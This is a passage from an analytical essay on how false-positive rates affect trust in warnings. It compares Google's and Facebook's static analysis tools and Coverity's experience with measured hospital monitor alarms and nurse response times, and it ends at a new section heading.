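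Pugh (2012), who leads the FindBugs project, reported in a talk that the engineers submitted about 8,000 reviews, sometimes several for the same warning. In more than 81% of the reviews, the engineer judged that the code must or should be fixed, so disbelief doesn't explain the low number of fixes. Pugh observes that the mistakes were not causing problems in production and that engineering effort is limited, so fixing an old bug takes time away from other work. In terms of the checking rule, users and testers had already exposed the bugs with a high V, and most of the remaining ones had a low V.

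The 16% may be somewhat too low. Pugh also reports that more than 1,500 issues disappeared from the code within several days, over twice the number of recorded fixes. The figures probably differ because an engineer can correct several similar mistakes under one bug report, or correct code without filing a report. Whatever the true rate, Google could not keep sorting warnings by hand on that scale.

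In the third attempt, FindBugs ran automatically whenever a developer sent a change for review, and its warnings appeared as comments beside the code. Developers could suppress false positives and filter out low-confidence warnings. Google dropped these comments in 2011, when it replaced its code-review software. Sadowski and colleagues say Google dropped them mainly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool, and because personal filters meant that colleagues saw different warnings about the same code. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that results arrived late or out of date. In 2014 only 35 developers at Google still ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

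Only the last of the three attempts is a fairly direct example of false alarms driving people away from a tool, and in that case Google's engineers name other causes as well.

### Google's limits for compilers and code review

While the FindBugs team was struggling, another group at Google was adding checks to Clang, a compiler for C++. A compiler translates source code into a program. When it finds something suspicious, it can print a warning and carry on, or report an error and stop. The Clang team had found that developers ignored warnings, so it made its checks report errors instead. Before switching on a new check, the team ran it over all of Google's code and corrected every existing instance, so that only new mistakes would stop anyone's work. Another group later built Error Prone, a similar tool for Java.

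A compiler error stops a developer from building their code, so Google allows no effective false positives from checks that raise one. The errors must also be easy to understand and fix, and must concern only correctness, not style.

Comments in code review can be wrong more often, because people expect some to be imperfect and think about them before acting. Google launched Tricorder in July 2013 to collect warnings from many separate analysers and show them to the author and reviewers of a change. Its limit is 10% effective false positives. The Tricorder team estimates the rate in advance by running a new analyser over existing code and checking a sample of its warnings by hand. The team also requires warnings to be important enough for developers to take seriously, and to appear often enough to be useful without overwhelming people.

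Google still uses some analysers that exceed the limit. A project can turn on optional ones for everyone working on it, and 2,500 projects had done so by January 2018. Google's code-search tool can also display results from noisier analyses. Dedicated cleanup teams sift through these results, but most developers never turn the display on. The tolerated error rate therefore depends on who reads the warnings and whether they have set aside time to do so.

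Individual developers can no longer set their own filters, partly because a private filter hides a tool's faults from the people who could fix them. One of Google's C++ style checkers had been checking Objective-C files by mistake, and the Objective-C developers had hidden all its output. After the Tricorder team removed the option to hide results, it began to receive bug reports, and it found and fixed the mistake.

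Developers also judge the same kind of error differently depending on when they see it. Google surveyed developers who had recently encountered a particular compiler error, and others who had received a proposed fix for the same problem in code they had already submitted. Those who saw the error in the compiler considered 74% of the issues "real problems", compared with 21% among those who received a fix. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to testing and review, which had probably removed the most harmful instances from the older code. The survey suggests that showing errors earlier can more than triple the share developers consider real, with no improvement in the detector, though a survey of opinions can't establish how many bugs were serious.

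### The not-useful rate

Tricorder measures developers' reactions through buttons attached to each warning. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a correction, and the author can click "Apply fix" to accept one that the analyser has prepared. Either can click "Not useful". Google calculates a rate for each analyser:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

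Under the 2015 policy, an analyser with a rate of 10% or more was put on probation, and its author had to show progress in improving it. Above 25%, the Tricorder team could switch it off immediately, though it usually worked with the author first. By 2018 the written policy was stricter. The team disabled an analyser above 10% until its author had improved it, but rarely had to disable one permanently.

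The procedure can catch a fault that nobody noticed before release. A code documentation analyser began on probation, and its author brought its "Not useful" rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, a new bug in the analyser caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The author used the clicks and the accompanying bug reports to find the cause, and released a fix in week 33.

In late 2014 the rate across all analysers was typically about 5%, and below 4% excluding those on probation. These low rates are based on the few warnings that received a click. On an average day Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, of which reviewers marked 716 "Please fix" and people marked 48 "Not useful", together 0.8% of the total. Most of the others never appeared on anyone's screen because they concerned lines that the developer had not changed, but Google could not count how many warnings people saw.

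The formula leaves out every warning people ignore. Such warnings are effective false positives, so the not-useful rate doesn't measure the quantity that the 10% limit is supposed to control. Suppose developers see 1,000 warnings from an analyser, ask for or apply a fix for 90, mark 10 as not useful and click nothing on the other 900. The not-useful rate is 10%. If they corrected 600 of the 900 in their own editors, they took no action on 310 warnings, and the rate of effective false positives is 31%. That rate is 1% if they corrected all 900 and 91% if they corrected none.

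Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of missing data. Many developers fix a problem before a reviewer sees it, which makes the analyser look worse than it is, while others ignore warnings they don't intend to fix, which makes it look better. The researchers still consider the clicks a good signal of annoyance. That may be true for a developer who is irritated today, but one who gave up on an analyser months ago has little reason to click. The rate could therefore stay low, or even fall, as developers stopped paying attention, so it may not detect alarm fatigue.

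Most of these warnings were also about minor issues. Style checkers produced about 79,000 findings a day, roughly 85% of the total, and received 416 of the 716 requests for a fix. The break-even precision for such warnings is high, as in the earlier example of the confusing name, so a strict limit makes sense. The same limit would be much harder to defend for an analysis that finds security holes.

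Strict criteria also let bugs through. Sadowski and colleagues say that many serious problems fail the criteria for compiler errors because no check can detect them with certainty or correct them mechanically. Code review, with its looser limit, catches some of these. As of 2018, however, Google did not widely use more sophisticated analyses that trace a value through many parts of a program. These analyses would have required investment, and Google's engineers would also have had to reduce the false positives of many of them dramatically or show only a small part of their output.

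### The origin of the 10% limit

In a footnote to the 2018 article, Sadowski and colleagues say that its first author initially chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". They add that the limit seems to suit developers well and matches the cutoff other companies use for similar systems.

In a footnote to the 2015 paper, Sadowski and colleagues make a similar claim, naming Coverity as one of the platforms with the same 10% threshold. They cite the announcement of Coverity's 2012 report on open source software. In that announcement, Coverity (2013) says that its tool had a false-positive rate of "just 9.7 percent" in open source projects. The company was advertising a measured result, and the announcement mentions no threshold or target. Coverity's founders had published a goal of 20% three years earlier. The reference therefore does not support the idea that two companies had independently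 settled on 10%.

The 9.7% figure was also only one of several measurements. An earlier Coverity report on the same scanning service put the average below 14%. Ayewah and colleagues cite a 2006 outside evaluation that found 13% of the tool's warnings seemed to describe impossible problems and 64% seemed to describe problems very likely to cause a fault.

Coverity and Google defined false positives differently. *Coverity Scan 2012* (2013), a commentary on the report from an engineer's point of view, notes that the tool found about 47,000 errors in open source code and that developers fixed about 22,000. If 9.7% of the warnings were false, that is about 4,600, which leaves more than 20,000 that were neither false nor fixed. Under Google's definition, every unfixed warning would count as an effective false positive, at least until someone fixed it. The rate would then be about 53%, far above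 a 10% limit that the same warnings would meet under Coverity's definition.

### Coverity's cycle of distrust

The figures of 20% and 30% come from *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), in which Coverity's founders and early employees describe turning a university research tool into a product. In their experience, a tool easily runs into problems when more than 30% of its reports are false, because people start to ignore it and the true bugs get lost among the false ones. Bessey and colleagues aim for less than 20% in the checkers they regard as stable, and they typically choose fewer false reports over finding more bugs when they can't have both.

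Bessey and colleagues drew on far more users than any of the laboratory experiments did, since about 700 customers had licensed the product by the end of 2009. But they give no data on how use of the tool varied with the share of false reports, so the 30% is an experienced seller's rule of thumb. Their sales method may also have influenced the figure. Before a sale, a Coverity engineer usually ran the tool on millions of lines of the customer's code and presented the results soon afterwards, with no time to pick out the good ones. The audience had never used the tool and had no reason to be patient with it.

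Coverity's paper "A Few Billion Lines of Code Later" describes a vicious cycle in which developers who distrust a tool are quick to call a complicated report false. This raises the apparent share of false reports, and trust falls further. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are false and 30 of the 80 true ones are hard to follow. If developers dismiss half of those 30 as false, they will count 35 false reports, and a tool that met Coverity's target of 20% will appear to have passed the 30% mark.

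True reports can start the cycle on their own. In one case, the tool correctly found code that wrote past the end of an array, but a programmer insisted that the language allowed writing one position past the end. After a heated argument, the two sides agreed to disagree. Coverity responded to such cases by dropping whole types of analysis. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors without too much difficulty, but the company could not explain them to enough of its users. Dropping analyses to avoid distrust lowered the tool's recall, because it left out real bugs that the tool could find.

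The average also matters less than the first few reports. Bessey and colleagues suggest that if roughly the first three are false, people tend to dismiss the whole tool. If each report is false independently of the others, the chance of three false ones in a row is the cube of the share of false reports:

| Share of false reports | Chance that the first three are all false | Expected number among 700 customers |
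|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 6 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 19 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 88 |

On this assumption, Coverity would lose few customers to bad luck at the start, even at 30%. But in practice false reports tend to cluster, because one mistake in analyzing a company's code can produce the same false report hundreds of times. Someone who opens that group first will see only false reports. The order in which a tool presents its reports could therefore matter as much as a modest improvement in precision, and it is much easier to change.

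Some false reports are also worse than others. An obviously foolish one makes the whole tool look foolish and can embarrass the person who persuaded the company to buy it. Bessey and colleagues are particularly wary of false positives that coworkers could turn into a joke. The percentage of reports that are false doesn't capture this, because it counts an absurd error the same as an understandable one.

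### Infer at Facebook

Facebook's experience with the tool Infer comes closest to an experiment. Infer looks for errors such as the use of a missing value, and it can find them by following a value through several procedures. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of delivering Infer's reports.

At first, Infer ran every night on all the code of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. The Infer team reviewed the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives, but developers acted on almost none of them. The team then set Infer to check each code change when a developer submitted it for review and to post its reports as comments. The fix rate, or the share of reported issues that developers resolved,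 rose to over 70%.

The nightly sample was small, but chance can't explain such a difference. If developers had been inclined to fix 70% of the issues, the probability that they would fix two or fewer out of 20 would be less than one in ten million. Several things changed at once, which is a more difficult problem than the small sample.

Facebook's developers emphasised the effort of switching between tasks. Someone who receives a report about old code must put aside the current problem and recall how the old code works, whereas a developer whose change is under review already has it in mind. They also mentioned relevance, since the person who has just written a line is probably the right one to correct it, while whoever wrote an old line may have left the company. Both effects fit the checking rule. Suppose 80% of reports are true and catching a real bug is worth 45 minutes, so a check is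 worth 36 minutes on average. A five-minute check during review is then well worth making. A month later, if the check takes 40 minutes because the developer has to relearn the code, ignoring the report is the better choice.

The bugs were different too, because the nightly list covered the whole app, including old errors that had caused no noticeable trouble, whereas in review Infer by default reports only problems that the change introduces. Reviewers could also see the comment, so an author who ignored it did so in front of a colleague. In review, Facebook counts a report as acted on when the developer updates the change and the report disappears, which can happen even if the report was false and the developer only rewrote the code to silence it.

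Distefano and colleagues say that the false-positive rate was the same in both cases, but they can't have known this precisely. They point out that nobody has time to judge every report in a large, constantly changing codebase, so they prefer not to make claims about true rates. New code probably contains more errors than code that has survived testing and use, so the same analysis could have produced a smaller share of false positives in review.

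The comparison still shows that developers may ignore a tool's reports even when few of them are false. Fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were believed to be false, which met Coverity's target, yet developers ignored them. The comparison is weak evidence about what would happen with a much less precise tool, because Facebook changed how it delivered the reports and tried to keep the precision constant.

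### Severity and audience

Distefano and colleagues explain that Facebook accepts more false positives when missing a bug would be more serious. It accepts more in reports of possible crashes than in advice about style, and more still for problems that threaten users' privacy or the security of the company's systems.

Some results fit this policy. One part of Infer looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. Developers fixed about 50% of these reports, compared with 70% for Infer's earlier checks, but they told the Infer team that they valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down. In the year to March 2018 they made over 2,500 fixes in response. Under Google's 2018 policy, an analyser whose reports developers ignored half the time would far exceed the limit, if Google could count ignored warnings.

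Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, traces untrusted data, such as text typed by a user, to places where it could do harm. It sends reports to different people depending on how reliable the reports are. When a developer submits a change, Zoncolan comments on it only if that type of report has proved very reliable. Less certain reports go to a security engineer on call, who has limited time and decides whether to involve the developer. The rest appear in a full list for security engineers reviewing a project. These engineers want to see every alarm, and when they find a false one, they report it to Zoncolan's developers, who use it to refine the analysis.

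About a third of Zoncolan's categories were active in code review when Distefano and colleagues wrote. Over six months, reports from these categories prevented 211 severe security problems, and the full list revealed another 122. Specialists received the categories that were too noisy for ordinary developers, so Facebook didn't have to interrupt everyone else. If it had deleted those categories instead, the additional 122 problems would have been harder to find.

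The people who received Zoncolan's reports acted on about 80% of them, a higher share than for Infer. Facebook's stated policy is to accept more false positives in security, but the published figures don't show how many its engineers would tolerate. That tolerance may never have been tested, because the specialists' corrections kept improving the tool.

O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, suggests that developers in general were becoming more patient with false positives. When he was a graduate student working on static analysis, the accepted view was that nobody would use a tool with a high false-positive rate. By 2017 he had seen people on various projects work through many false reports to find any real bugs. He quotes a description of a very expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged sound code apparently at random, but was still worth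 buying because it found bugs that people overlooked.

O'Callahan offers no measurements and says he doesn't know the cause, though he wonders whether people had come to appreciate the value of finding subtle bugs. That would raise V and so lower the break-even precision. Another possibility is that companies require developers to go through the reports whether they find them useful or not. One developer who commented on the post guessed which product the quotation described, agreed with the description and called the tool "the bane of my existence". People can keep using a tool they resent, so continued use is poor evidence that they find its error rate acceptable.

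### Gaps in the companies' records

None of the companies had a control group of comparable developers working without the warnings. Google's graphs show certain mistakes becoming rarer, or no longer increasing, after Tricorder began to flag them. This happened with several checks, which makes coincidence less likely, but it is still hard to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, or whether developers would have responded just as well to a slightly noisier tool.

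Google's policy makes the last question harder to answer. If the Tricorder team repairs or disables every analyser that goes above 10%, developers rarely see a noisy one for long, and Google collects little evidence about how they would treat it. Success under a 10% limit shows that the limit is strict enough, but a 20% limit might have worked equally well and caught more bugs. The published figures also don't show whether one bad analyser makes developers less likely to respond to the good ones, although fear of this effect is an important reason to have a common limit.

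Failures are also harder to find in print than successes. Google's engineers wrote candidly about FindBugs, but the fullest account of its three failures appeared after they had a successful replacement to describe. A company that buys a tool and then abandons it has little reason to publish anything, and sometimes it isn't allowed to. Ayewah and colleagues noted in 2007 that licences for commercial tools generally forbade customers to publish evaluations. The same paper omits a direct numerical comparison between Google's code and Sun's because of Google's confidentiality rules.

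A company with a system like Tricorder could fill some of these gaps by showing randomly chosen teams a noisier version of an analyser and recording what they did with each warning, including the ones they ignored. Google tries new analyses on small groups before releasing them generally, but those developers volunteered to see experimental results and are probably more forgiving than their colleagues.

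## Measurements of hospital alarms and staff responses

Hospital monitors stay in use for years, unlike the noisy analysers that Google disables. This lets researchers count the alarms, compare each with the patient's recorded heart rhythm or a video, and measure how long a nurse takes to respond.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the fullest counts of hospital alarms. It uses every signal and alarm stored during March 2013 from the 77 beds in five adult intensive care units (ICUs) at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would hear an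 alarm from them about every four minutes, as well as those from neighbouring beds.

Alarm counts vary widely. An older research database of ICU patients had 48 alarms per bed per day. It included only patients with a pressure sensor in an artery. Drew and colleagues point out that such patients are usually sedated, so they move less and set off fewer alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day count at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore that averaged 350 alerts per bed per day, and 771 in one ICU.

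Four nurse researchers in San Francisco judged whether 12,671 audible alarms for arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms, were true or false. They looked at ten seconds of recording from seven leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and checked blood pressure and oxygen signals if they needed more evidence. For example, they counted an alarm for a stopped heart as true if the patient's blood pressure fell to near zero at the same moment or the medical record showed a cardiac arrest, and as false if any lead showed a heartbeat. Pairs of researchers rated 300 of the alarms independently and agreed on 95% of them.

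| Alarm | Condition that triggers it | Alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic activity with no proper heartbeat | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more fast beats starting in the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more beats from the lower chambers at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 95% |
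| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

Of the alarms judged, 88.8% were false, so precision was about 11%. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a "false positive rate", using the phrase as software engineers do. One patient with an unusually weak signal produced 45% of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. A more serious limitation is that the six types made up only 3% of the audible alarms. The researchers did not judge the far more numerous alarms for blood pressure, breathing and oxygen.

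True alarms were also often useless. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device automatically ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, and treatment guidelines advise against giving drugs for shorter ones. So although 13% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms were true, only 0.3% met the guidelines' criterion for treatment. Those 12 episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

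Loose electrodes explain few of the false alarms, since the signal was poor in only 9% of them. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead, so software that used all seven leads could have avoided them. Unsuitable settings caused many other alarms. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

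### Actionable alarms

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covers 24 observational studies of monitor alarms. Most of them reported the share of alarms that were actionable, meaning that they called for a clinical response. That share ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult ICUs, from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and from 3% to 13% in children's ICUs. It was 1% on the one children's ward and 17% in a recovery room for adults and children.

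The lowest figure for adult ICUs, the 0.3% from San Francisco, covers only ventricular tachycardia, and the other adult ICU studies range from 3% to 26%. The 36% comes from a surgical ward where researchers counted only oxygen alarms, about ten per patient per day. Paine and colleagues state in their discussion that 74% to 99% of alarms were not actionable, but with the surgical ward included the range should start at 64%. They also rate the studies as generally low in quality. Often a single person had decided which alarms were actionable, and only four of the 24 studies met the review's criteria for a lower risk of bias.

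One of those four, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), separates wrong alarms from accurate ones that needed no response. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, half in the ICU and half on a general ward. Research assistants watched the recordings and classified each alarm, and a physician checked their decisions. An alarm was valid if it correctly described the patient's condition. A valid alarm was actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside.

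The table compares their results with those of a 1997 ICU study, as summarised in *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*.

| Unit | Alarms | Wrong | Accurate but not actionable | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU, 1997 | 2,942 | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Children's ICU, 2012–13 | 1,014 | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| Children's ward, 2012–13 | 1,431 | 61% | 38% | 1% |

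The two ICUs had similar shares of actionable alarms, but the reasons for the useless alarms were very different. The figures don't prove that monitors became more accurate, because the researchers used different definitions and the later study left out technical alarms. In the Philadelphia ICU, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable, so accuracy is not enough. Better sensors could hardly have helped, because the monitor already measured heart rate correctly. The problem was an alarm limit that healthy or stable children often crossed.

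Recent measurements suggest that brief alarms are still common. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Many lasted only two seconds, too short for a nurse to cross the room before they stopped. However, an alarm's length is only a rough guide to its importance. A baby whose oxygen dips repeatedly may need attention even if each dip is short.

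### Response times on film

Bonafide and colleagues filmed the patients mainly to find out whether useless alarms make nurses slower to answer later ones. They placed up to six cameras in each room and recorded for up to six hours, covering the monitor, the patient and every door or window through which someone could look in. Most alarms for clinical conditions also sent the nurse a text message with the room number and the word "monitor", but no information about what was wrong.

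The researchers timed responses only to potentially critical alarms (those for life-threatening arrhythmias or vital signs outside the set limits) that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They measured the time until the nurse entered or looked into the room. For each such alarm, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the preceding 120 minutes. They excluded alarms from the first two hours of each session because this count was incomplete, which left 647 alarms.

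| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Critical alarms timed | Minutes until nurses had answered half | Minutes until they had answered 75% | Minutes until they had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| ICU, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| ICU, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 |
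| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 |

In the ICU, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was slightly shorter at the highest level, but the slowest responses took longer. After 80 or more useless alarms, a quarter of critical alarms there went unanswered for nearly an hour. That quarter is only about 15 alarms, which could have come from one or two children. An hour's delay may also not measure a response to the alarm, because timing stopped at the nurse's next visit, whatever the reason for it.

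The significance test compared responses by the same nurse, so the result isn't just due to some nurses being quicker than others. The difference between the lowest level and each of the others was significant in both units. The difference between the middle and highest levels was not, so it is unclear whether more alarms would have slowed responses further once there were 30 in two hours.

### Busy patients and busy nurses

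A very sick child sets off more alarms and needs more care. The nurse may be slow to answer an alarm because they are preparing the child's next infusion, even if they take every alarm seriously. Suppose nurses respond in 3 minutes when they are free and 15 minutes when they are occupied, however many alarms they have heard. If the nurse of a patient with few alarms is occupied 20% of the time and the nurse of a patient with many alarms is occupied 60% of the time, their average response times are 5.4 and 10.2 minutes. The average is nearly twice as long for the patient with more alarms, even though repeated alarms have not made either nurse less responsive.

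Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Timing only alarms that sounded in an empty room may add another bias, because nurses tend to stay with patients they are worried about. One child, whom the researchers excluded from the main analysis, had 1,430 alarms in five hours, and the nurse was at the bedside for 1,378 of them. A nurse who does leave such a patient may have good reason to think the child is safe, or something urgent to do elsewhere.

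The other study of exposure in the review by Paine and colleagues, on the surgical ward with the oxygen alarms, also suggests that workload slowed responses. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. But the researchers found no association between response time and the number of false alarms. If nurses had been discounting the alarms because so many were wrong, response time should have depended more on the number of false alarms than on the total.

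The Philadelphia team then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit for 551 hours in a larger study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017. The adjusted median response time in the study was 10.4 minutes, while Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives an average of seven minutes.

Response times depended heavily on the type of alarm and the patient. Nurses answered alarms for lethal arrhythmias in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that they took 5.3 minutes to reach patients on the complex care service, compared with 11.1 minutes for other patients. They also came sooner if an earlier alarm from the same patient had required intervention, or if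 no family member was in the room. These patterns fit the checking rule. A child who has already needed help is more likely to need it again, which raises p, and a family member at the bedside can call for help, which lowers V.

Workload also affected response times. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. Response times grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, so they more than doubled in six hours. Tiredness, unfinished tasks and the day's alarms all accumulate over a shift, so we can't tell from this trend which of them slowed the nurses down.

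The hospital's list of factors omits the recent number of non-actionable alarms, which was the main subject of the 2015 study. *Acceptability, feasibility, and cost of using video to evaluate alarm fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the two-hour count as a proxy for acute alarm fatigue. The larger study's researchers concluded that chronic fatigue, from long exposure to non-actionable alarms, may matter more. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, which fits this idea, but they may also have hurried because they were less confident about which alarms they could safely leave. Nobody followed the same nurses over several years, so the study can't separate chronic fatigue from growing skill.

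Nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia takes as a sign that they were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. If so, a slow average response across all alarms may do little harm, because the delays fall mostly on alarms that don't matter.

However, the definition of an actionable alarm may account for part of this result. Actionable alarms can prompt fast responses, but a fast response can also make an alarm look actionable. If a child's oxygen level drops for three minutes and then recovers, a nurse who arrives after 30 seconds may give oxygen, and the alarm then counts as actionable because it led to treatment. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes and finds the child well, reviewers may class the same alarm as non-actionable. The 2015 definition addresses this by including alarms that should have led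 to treatment, but reviewers still have to judge this from a video in which the child recovered.

### Repeated reminders and drug alerts

Electronic medical records offer a better chance to separate the effects of repetition and workload because they log every alert and what the clinician did with it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, they received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccination, and 326,203 warnings about drug allergies or interactions between drugs.

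Ancker and colleagues tested overload and habituation, which they call desensitisation, as explanations for ignored alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them about the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

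A 30% fall in the acceptance rate is large enough that adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician who receives three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the rate to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit. This assumes that the reminders themselves cause the fall. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and adjusted for their patients' illnesses, but clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways.

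The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. This is only weak evidence against workload as an explanation, because an annual total is a poor measure of time pressure. A clinician who works two days a week may see few patients in a year and still be rushed at every appointment. The study had no data on interruptions or time pressure, so the result doesn't rule out overload from having too little time during a visit.

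To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

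Clinicians may override repeated reminders out of consistent judgement rather than habituation. After overriding a reminder the first time, clinicians overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52% after accepting it. If a clinician has already decided that a reminder doesn't apply to a patient, repeating it adds no information, and changing its colour or wording would not make it more useful.

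Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so over 99% were effective false positives by Google's definition. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and doctors 0.2%, perhaps because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and are more willing to take advice about drugs. Researchers usually quote an override rate of 49% to 96%, from a 2006 review. These figures don't measure how often the warnings or the clinicians were wrong. A doctor may override a correct warning about two drugs because the patient has taken both safely for years, or because the doctor already plans to monitor the risk.

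*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) also links overrides to alert volume. It describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, and reported a greater loss of vigilance. This evidence is weak because the study relied partly on nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier wards could explain the difference.

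### Why hospitals keep noisy monitors

Almost every monitor in these studies would exceed Google's 10% limit. Hospitals keep them because the people who hear the alarms have much less freedom than programmers, and because a missed alarm can be fatal.

At the Philadelphia hospital, every ICU patient had continuous monitoring, and on the ward a physician decided who needed it. Nurses could not change an alarm limit without a physician's order. In San Francisco, nurses could adjust some settings but not the technical alarms, which the manufacturer had set permanently. A hospital can choose a different manufacturer, but that might not reduce false alarms. In San Francisco, 67% of asystole alarms were false, compared with 91% in a research database from another manufacturer's monitors.

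*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews research on wireless sensors that hospitals were trying out on patients. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed, though these counts don't show how large the effects were. In several studies the alerts were so disruptive that staff didn't adopt the system, and some hospitals disabled them because earlier trials had exhausted the nurses. Rejecting the alerts in this way looks much like the behaviour of developers who abandoned a tool, and it suggests that nurses put up with bedside monitors because they have no choice.

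In San Francisco there were 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia and 12 life-threatening episodes, or about 322 alarms per episode. If each check took one minute, nurses would spend a little over five hours on checks per episode, which few people would think too much for a chance to save a life. But the same reasoning fails when a hospital applies it to every alarm. One-minute checks of all 381,560 audible alarms would take 6,359 hours a month, enough to occupy eight or nine nurses day and night, for an average of 66 patients.

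Designers and hospitals also have reasons to prefer a false alarm to a miss. Under the American standard, heart monitors should not count very small electrical signals as heartbeats, because a stopped heart can still produce them. Manufacturers often set the minimum signal size even higher. This makes a monitor less likely to miss a stopped heart, but it causes false alarms when a patient's real heartbeats produce weak signals. Hospitals can also add to the problem through their own settings. The San Francisco hospital had changed the alert for accelerated ventricular rhythm from a silent text message, the factory setting, to an audible warning. Guidelines don't recommend treating this rhythm, and the warning accounted for a third of the alarms that the researchers judged. The hospital silenced it after seeing their results.

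An alarm can remain in use after doctors abandon the theory behind it. In the 1960s doctors believed that isolated extra heartbeats led to dangerous arrhythmias, so manufacturers built monitors to detect them and nurses treated them with drugs. In 1989 a clinical trial showed that patients on such drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Nearly 25 years later, the San Francisco monitors still flagged these beats 854,901 times in a month. The hospital had set these alarms to appear without sound, but was reluctant to disable them because they can occasionally warn of a dangerous reaction to a drug.

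Nurses can ignore alarms they can't remove. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that before ICU nurses received a training manual, they checked the alarm and either dealt with its cause or told a doctor in 39% of cases. In the other 61%, they silenced it, switched it off without investigating, answered late or did not respond.

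## What developers, nurses and accident investigators report

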